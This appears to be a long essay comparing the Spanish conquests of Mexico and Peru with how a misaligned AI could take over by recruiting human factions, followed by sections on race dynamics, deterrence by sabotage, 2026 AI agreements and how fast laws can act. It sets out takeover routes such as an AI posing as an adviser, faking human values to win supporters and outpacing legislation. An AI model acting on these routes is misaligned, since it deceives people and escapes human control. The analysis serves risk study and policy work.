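Outsiders have used divide and rule against other large states. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company won control of Bengal largely because Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army, had secretly agreed to change sides. In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels who had taken Beijing, and the Manchus ruled China until 1912. Both men had an urgent problem at home that a powerful outsider offered to solve.

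### Disease, technology and experience

Several readers told Kokotajlo that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. He added a caveat that such takeovers might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. One of his reasons is that Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without any plague to help him. This is good evidence against the view that only disease can explain such victories, but Afonso wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire.

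Kokotajlo gives his other reasons in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* (2020), where he wrote down his expectations before reading and scored them afterwards. He found that smallpox had ravaged Tlaxcala too. He also thought that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before the disease arrived, and so might well have won without it. His source for this was a nineteenth-century history, evidently William Prescott's, and the books in Dyck's review try to correct histories of that kind. If Townsend is right about the date of the arrest, Cortés was a guest rather than a ruler for most of those months.

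The order of events in Mexico weakens Kokotajlo's argument. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out before the smallpox epidemic and lost to them after it. This doesn't prove that smallpox decided the war, because Cortés also had more allies and a fleet the second time, but Kokotajlo was too quick to drop his caveat. In Peru, disease mattered mostly because it helped start the civil war.

Townsend gives the most weight to technology. She finds that horses, steel armour and long-range weapons made the Spaniards nearly invincible on open ground. In the campaign of 1521, they fought for several weeks before one of them died of his wounds. She agrees that they would have starved or lost without allies, but argues that technology kept the allies loyal, because they saw that their own towns couldn't survive Spanish attacks. Restall distrusts explanations based on European superiority, but Townsend's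 doesn't require Europeans to have had superior minds, since she traces the gap in technology to how early each continent had suitable crops for farming.

Kokotajlo ranks horses first and steel armour second, though he notes that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He suspects that the ships on the lake mattered more than he had expected. He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. This conclusion rests only on intuition, and the hypothetical warriors would have lacked the reinforcements that reached Cortés by sea.

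The evidence that experience helped the Spaniards is better for Peru. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, according to Kokotajlo's notes, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. Atahualpa let the Spaniards past his forts and walked into an ambush, and his generals then obeyed him while he was a prisoner. Atahualpa and his generals would have been more careful if they had known what had happened to Moctezuma.

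Both conquests are hard to imagine without factions, but division alone doesn't make a people easy to conquer. The Maya had many small states, and Spain didn't defeat the last of them until 1697. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions thinks this fragmentation made the Maya more resilient. Invaders could find allies among them but had no single ruler to capture. The Aztecs and Incas were unlucky to have both resentful subjects and a ruler whose capture could paralyse the state.

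### How far the comparison applies to AI

Like Karnofsky, Kokotajlo thinks an AI could win through human allies. It might start as one side's adviser and end up in charge, which is close to what happened in Mexico. A government losing a war could have as good a reason to accept an AI's help as Tlaxcala had to accept Cortés's. Today's rivalries among states and firms would also give an AI many potential allies, and it could approach all of them at once, whereas Cortés had to work through a few translators.

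The conquests make the outlook seem better than it is in one respect, because the Spaniards always needed people. They wanted labour and tribute, and they needed Tlaxcalan soldiers for their next war, so Tlaxcala could still bargain long after 1521. A self-sufficient AI would not need people, and the Kaqchikel got bad terms even from a conqueror who needed workers. But while an AI still depends on human allies, they can refuse to help it. If Tlaxcala had refused to help Cortés in July 1520, he would probably have been defeated.

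In another respect, the conquests make humanity's position look worse than it is. The Aztecs couldn't have known what the Spaniards would bring, whereas people have been reading warnings about misaligned AI for decades and can study weaker systems. Some states that had more time to watch European expansion, such as Japan, avoided conquest.

A warning would very likely have saved Atahualpa from the ambush at Cajamarca, but it is less clear that one would have saved Tenochtitlan. By the time the Tlaxcalans turned down the Aztec envoys, they had known the Spaniards for ten months and had joined them in a massacre at the city of Cholula. Manco's brothers also knew exactly whom they were joining. Knowledge protects people from surprise, but it doesn't stop a faction from deciding it will do better on the other side.

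Whether a faction would reach the same conclusion about an AI depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect to survive a Spanish victory. Anyone who believed a misaligned AI would kill its helpers too would have no reason to help it. But the AI would only have to convince a few of the people it approached that it was safe, or that they could control it. Those trying to hold a coalition together would need to offer these people something better, and do so early. The Aztecs offered Tlaxcala an alliance only after decades of war, when they badly needed its help.

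## Rival states and firms as an obstacle to united defence

The cities of central Mexico had been fighting one another for decades before Cortés arrived and exploited their divisions. The states and firms that might build a superintelligence are also already rivals, so an AI wouldn't have to create divisions to exploit. Rivalry is an even bigger problem for efforts to prevent superintelligence, because one capable developer that refuses to stop is enough for those efforts to fail.

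### Why developers who want to stop may race

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to cooperate alone. Suppose developers A and B can each hold back from building a superintelligence or race to build one. The best outcome for each is that both hold back. The worst is to hold back alone, since the other would then get the technology first and might lose control of it anyway. In the table, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

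| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone when both hold back or when both race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A therefore does better by holding back only if p is above one half, so two developers who would both rather stop can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

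Verification helps by raising p, and more of it is needed as the number of developers grows. Suppose A thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently, and that any one of them can spoil the agreement. With four others, the chance that all of them hold back is about 66 percent. With ten, it is about 35 percent, and A should race if the payoffs are the same.

Some developers may prefer winning alone to joint restraint. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust then doesn't help, but inspectors still can. If they catch a cheat with probability d, and the other developer then races too, both get 1. Cheating is therefore worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 for joint restraint if d is above one third. Inspectors could deter cheating even if they missed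 more than half of it, provided they caught the rest before the cheat had won.

A shared belief in the danger changes the payoffs. Developers who think a superintelligence would probably kill its makers won't value winning alone at 4, and if they are certain it would kill everyone, racing gains them nothing. But each also has to know that the other believes this. If only A is alarmed, A expects that if it stops, it will stop alone.

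### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

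When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

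The formulas for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable any of them are. When teams can see each other's capability, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

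These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of μ. The model also leaves out treaties, and its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers disagree enormously about that. The finding about information is a reason to be cautious about swapping capability results when nobody has agreed to any limits. It doesn't count against inspecting a pause, because inspectors would be checking restraint as well as capability.

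Political scientists who worry more about war than accidents can reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on AI about as capable as people, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he sees fierce competition already leading companies to cut corners. Each could be right about the danger they have in mind, in which case openness would make war less likely but accidents more likely.

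### Fearing the rival more than the machine

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Governments have come close to that attitude. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

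A government that is losing the race might also attack. The leading state could promise, even sincerely, to respect its rivals and share the benefits. But if a superintelligence made that state overwhelmingly strong, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Bargaining theorists consider this kind of commitment problem one of the main causes of war. The weaker state may prefer fighting now, while it has a chance, to depending on its rival's goodwill for ever. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for the temptation, neither of which led to an attack: the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

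In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon gives the main reason to doubt this argument. He thinks even a state with very advanced AI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them. It couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. So the loser of the race would still be too dangerous to invade, and would have less reason to start a war.

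Fearon's argument is strong for AI at roughly human level but less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might find a method neither side had thought of. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike. Preventive war over AI therefore seems unlikely, but the risk is not negligible, and the states most likely to fight such a war are the ones a united defence would need most.

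### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the same fear can keep the peace. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that bids for superintelligence expects its rivals to wreck the project. A rival would start with espionage, and could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. It could go on to openly launch cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and bomb the data centre as a late resort. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

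This scheme is attractive partly because it doesn't require states to trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium hopeless without verification, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and because armies want the capabilities a moratorium would ban. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and to agree in advance which attacks count as limited. The standoff would delay superintelligence while states worked out safer terms.

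The blogger thezvi's main objection in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* is that deterrence works only if everyone believes in it. Each government has to recognize a bid for superintelligence, consider it intolerable and expect others to act on the same view. Nobody agrees on what counts as the threshold for superintelligence, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. States have seldom attacked a rival to stop its weapons programme, and North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its own. Because developers keep backups, thezvi doubts that limited sabotage would delay a project by even a few months.

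If developers protect their projects well against hackers and spies, the threat of sabotage becomes more dangerous to carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that only missiles would then be left as a deterrent. This seems to be the most serious flaw in the scheme, because developers have good reasons to improve their security anyway, including keeping criminals from stealing their models. Imperfect deterrence can still be useful, since a government that thinks there is a one in three chance of sabotage may prefer to negotiate.

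### The agreements of late 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. American officials proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The same week, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. President Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

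The two governments then agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and the Chinese version of the agreement just says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, but neither side has committed to slowing down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), so there is no restraint to verify yet.

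Other governments have asked for more. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 9 November a smaller group signed the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine national leaders, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

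*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the signatories set no common limits on risk. Bessent did take part in the discussions, but an agreement without the two leading AI powers can't prevent a superintelligence. It can establish standards that they might adopt later.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also called for global governance of AI. China has founded an AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of its founding members, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries would see a ban on superintelligence as a way for rich countries to keep their lead, much as they see talks on pandemic data that way.

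Both leading AI powers already restrict exports. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and China added several AI technologies to its export-control list in 2020. These controls slow the spread of technology, but they also give each country another reason to distrust the other.

### More parties than any treaty has signatories

Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and retrain, including to remove safeguards. Freely available models have also overtaken expensive ones within a few years. Nielsen gives the example of GPT-3.

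Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Most of those people couldn't build a superintelligence, because training one would probably take far more computing power than running an existing model. But an agreement that bound only the leading developers would gain only the time that the companies close behind them needed to catch up. A short lag between developers would also weaken deterrence by sabotage. If an attack set the leader back three months and the next developer was three months behind, the attack would change who was in front without gaining the world much time.

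Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, think conventional arms control won't work for AI, because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance through special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The idea is promising, since commercial self-interest helped phase out CFCs, but a civilian laboratory could build a misaligned superintelligence without breaking the cartel's rules.

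### People who might welcome an AI in charge

Some people may not want a united defence. Someone who distrusts politicians, or who thinks a superintelligence would make wiser decisions, might prefer to put it in charge. By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council in September that people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

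Such people would presumably want an AI that shares human values, but a misaligned AI would try to appear to share them. It could then win supporters without bribes or threats, because they would sincerely believe that its opponents were standing in the way of a better world. Unlike Tlaxcala's leaders, who had to weigh one dangerous ally against another, these supporters might see no danger in the AI.

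### What rivals can do for each other

Division also has advantages. If a single world project built the only superintelligence and got it wrong, no other advanced AI could notice or resist. Rival developers have strong reasons to look for each other's failures and publicize them. Competition also gives users alternatives. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer of 2026, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China instead (Roytburg).

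This is a real benefit, but it depends on the AIs being independent. Developers train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so different models might share the same flaw. The AIs might also prefer one another to humans, as Karnofsky warns. An agreement to stop at a dangerous threshold would keep most of the benefits of competition below that threshold. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, so at least one leading developer doesn't claim that the race makes restraint impossible.

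Bitter enemies have also united against a greater danger. Winston Churchill had opposed Soviet communism since 1917, and Stalin supplied Hitler with grain and oil from 1939 until the summer of 1941. Yet Churchill promised the Soviet Union help on the day Germany invaded it, and American supplies followed within months. The alliance held until Germany surrendered, although its members distrusted one another throughout and the Americans hid the atomic bomb project from Stalin.

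Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Churchill had warned Stalin about German troop movements that April, but Stalin suspected a British trick to draw him into the war. The Soviet Union was large enough to survive that mistake. A government that hears about a dangerous AI from its main rival could easily make the same one, so the channel between Washington and Beijing will be much more useful if officials have already used it for minor incidents.

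## How fast laws and institutions can act

Governments that agree about a danger still have to turn their agreement into enforceable rules. Treaties often take years, as the pandemic talks show, and domestic laws can take nearly as long. The history of the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, gives a fair idea of the normal pace.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Lawmakers were still debating the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*. The Act came into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal.

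The EU AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, officials wanted more time to write the standards and guidelines companies need in order to comply. The European Commission says most of these duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys apply from 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the law was proposed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time.

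The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which bear more directly on superintelligence, came sooner than these dates suggest and have applied since August 2025. But even they took more than four years, during which OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

The postponement took about seven months, much less time than the law had taken. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, dates the proposal to November 2025, the political agreement to May 2026 and the adoption to 29 June 2026. The change was narrow, and lawmakers had to finish before the old deadline in August. They were also removing a burden on companies, which meets less resistance than imposing one.

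### Orders that took hours or days

Agencies can act far more quickly under powers they already have. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic in a letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Two weeks later the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

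The department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the law as a strained fit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the order involved even less process than the voluntary vetting scheme President Trump had set up ten days earlier.

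The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could also find. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the letter did not specify the concern. A slower process might have established who was right before anyone lost access.

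California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, five days after the latest incident involving its cars but almost six months after similar incidents in May. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the department barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though the order didn't require it (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

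Both agencies could act this fast because legislators had given them the necessary powers years before. Congress passed the export-control statute in 2018, and California gave the department authority over self-driving cars in 2012. Each order also applied to a single company that had central control over its product. Finally, both companies complied. Anthropic objected to the process, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

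Orders like these are mainly useful for prevention, because a developer might comply with them but a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to. The June order would have done little to prevent harm from the models themselves, because it cut off their users but left the models on Anthropic's servers. To protect people from a model itself, an order would have to stop the developer from running it, and preferably from training it.

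Orders issued under delegated authority are also easy to reverse. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Someone who wants to lift such an order has to persuade a few officials rather than a whole legislature, which would help an AI that was very good at persuasion.

### A century of thinking in two years

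If an AI thought 50 times faster than a person, to pick a number for illustration, it would do 100 years' worth of thinking during a two-year legislative process. At 1,000 times human speed, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, it would do 2,000 years' worth.

| Process | Calendar time | Thinking time at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal to last high-risk duties | 7.3 years | 364 years |
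| AI Act, proposal to force | 3.3 years | 164 years |
| A two-year law | 2 years | 100 years |
| Postponement of the high-risk duties | 7 months | 30 years |
| Waymo ban, from the latest incident | 5 days | 8 months |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 5 hours | 10 days |

Ten days is enough time for the AI to plan a response to a letter. It would have longer if it noticed that officials were about to send one.

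But experiments, construction and transport would still take time, which limits the gain from faster thinking, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the shopping trip. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and the rest can't be hurried, an AI that thinks 50 times faster completes the project 1/(1 − f + f/50) times faster. A two-year project would still take about a year if thinking makes up half of that time, a little under three months if it makes up 90 percent, and about three weeks if it makes up 99 percent.

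An AI's speed advantage depends on what it is trying to do. Finding flaws in software is almost all thinking when the AI can test its ideas on a copy of the program. Building an independent supply of chips and electricity is mostly physical work, which is slow unless the AI finds a much faster way to do it. Recruiting human helpers falls in between, because the AI has to wait for people to read its messages and decide. Laws therefore have the most time to work against an AI that still needs factories and people.

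The same formula applies to governments that use AI. AI tools could probably speed up work on technical standards, whose slow drafting was the stated reason for delaying the AI Act. They would help less with the bargaining between parties, ministries and countries that takes up much of the time it takes to pass a law, because the negotiators answer to constituents and have to be persuaded.

### Rules that act at machine speed

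Institutions can also keep up with a fast opponent by deciding on a response in advance and letting a machine carry it out. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes, already down about 4 percent, fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes. Automated traders were selling to one another faster than people could follow. At 2:45:28 p.m. a mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. Prosecutors took until 2015 to charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

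The pause worked because the exchange had chosen a suitable signal beforehand. The market-wide circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the 1987 crash did not trigger that day because they required a fall of 10 percent. Some individual shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators later added pauses for single shares and lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7 percent. Trading halted four times in March 2020.

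A threshold can also be too low. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The breakers closed the market twice in four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and the regulator then suspended the breakers.

California has a rule of this type for driverless cars, although a person has to trigger it. Emergency officials can send an electronic order that requires a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that don't comply risk losing their permits.

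A circuit breaker for AI development would need a signal that rises before a system becomes dangerous and that developers can't easily hide or manipulate. The EU's AI Act already uses a simple one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law. But crossing it triggers documentation and safety duties, not a halt, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

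In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure closer to what a model can do. It shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea, developers could adopt common limits, and each could promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's loss figures in reply, but he warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a model could stay within the limit and still acquire dangerous skills.

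The candidate signals currently conflict on whether AI progress has suddenly accelerated. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of what models can do show no such acceleration. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest that the measures differ because some models use longer outputs better than others. An alarm set to respond to sudden acceleration would have gone off if it tracked loss, but not if it tracked either index.

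The choice may get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure. Developers also calculate loss on their own computers, whereas everyone can see a share price. OpenAI's test text was its own code, which outsiders can't inspect. A useful automatic rule would at least need an independent body to take the measurements.

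### How many legislative cycles may remain

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the speedup (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

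Largely because of that report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If a company had to choose between this system alone and the world's best human researchers without AI, it would choose the system. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Neither milestone is quite superintelligence, but a law meant to prevent superintelligence would ideally apply before AI could do the research needed to build it.

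The next table shows how many laws a legislature could pass one after another between early December 2026 and several possible dates. The first column of results is based on the time the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force, and the last on the time its postponement took.

| Date | At 3.3 years per law | At 2 years | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
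| Mid-2028, the latest result from their simple models | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Mid-2031, Musk's date for AI surpassing all human intelligence | 1.4 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| End of 2046, a much slower case | 6.1 | 10 | 33 |

If the forecast for 2027 is right, a law proposed now would come too late even if legislators passed it in only two years. At the AI Act's pace, it would come into force in early 2030.

The forecast could easily be wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable tasks had reached only about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Forecast dates that move by a year or more within months are a poor basis for scheduling legislation, though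 the latest change was to an earlier date.

The fall in OpenAI's loss may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of human research and spare computing power at once. If so, much of the acceleration would be a one-off catch-up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake.

Kapoor and colleagues expect organizations to adapt slowly whatever the technology can do, which would give lawmakers much more time. METR's tests provide some support for expecting delays. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is direct evidence about "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Lifland and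 colleagues extrapolate research taste in one of their forecasting models, which predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. If taste improves more slowly than they project, legislators may have time to pass several laws and correct the first after seeing how it works.

Legislators could act before settling this disagreement. A short statute could authorize an agency to halt the training of a dangerous model and require the agency to name in advance the signals that would trigger a halt, leaving the other details for later. If a legislature took up the statute now and moved as fast as the EU did in postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, it would pass the statute in July 2027.

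## States that modernized to avoid conquest

Japan, Siam and Ethiopia all faced much stronger powers in the nineteenth century and were still independent in 1914. They relied on defensive modernization, which means adopting a rival's weapons, industry and administration to stay independent. Their history is the best evidence for the objection, because they started far behind, saw the danger and closed enough of the gap to avoid conquest. But other states tried to modernize and still lost their independence.

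### Japan

Japan's military government, the shogunate, had kept nearly all foreigners out for over two centuries. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War (1839–42) convinced some Japanese officials that Japan needed Western science, but they did little about it until July 1853, when American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived and demanded that Japan open up. Treaties soon took away Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

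Japan was badly placed to respond because the shogun directly ruled only about 15 percent of the country, and some 260 lords had their own armies and taxes. In 1868 four of the lords' domains overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. They had promised to expel foreigners, but once in power they copied foreign methods. Within a few years the new government abolished the domains and introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a national land tax. Many people hated these changes, and some peasants rebelled because of a rumour that the new telegraph lines carried blood for foreigners to drink. Samurai who had lost their incomes also rebelled, until the government crushed their last and best-known revolt in 1877.

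Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its separate courts in Japan, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. In the war with Russia, its battleships came from British shipyards, foreign lenders paid for much of the fighting, and an alliance with Britain discouraged France from joining Russia's side. By then Japan was a conqueror itself, and it annexed Korea in 1910.

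### Putting the technology into Japanese

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that Japan industrialized, while other countries didn't, because its government made Western technical knowledge available in Japanese. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

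Japanese didn't have words for much of the technology. Soon after Perry arrived, the shogunate set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce dictionaries, so that translators would use the same terms. One translator coined *denshin* for "telegraph" from the characters for "electric" and "message", which made it easy to remember. Of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885, at least 74 percent worked for the government. The national library's collection of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. It could afford all this because by 1884 it collected about eight times as much tax per person as China did.

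To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry stood to gain from them. They compared the wording of English technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Manuals on textile yarn share a lot of vocabulary with the patents, while manuals on charcoal share very little. If written knowledge mattered, industries whose manuals closely matched the patents should have grown faster, but only where people could read about the technology.

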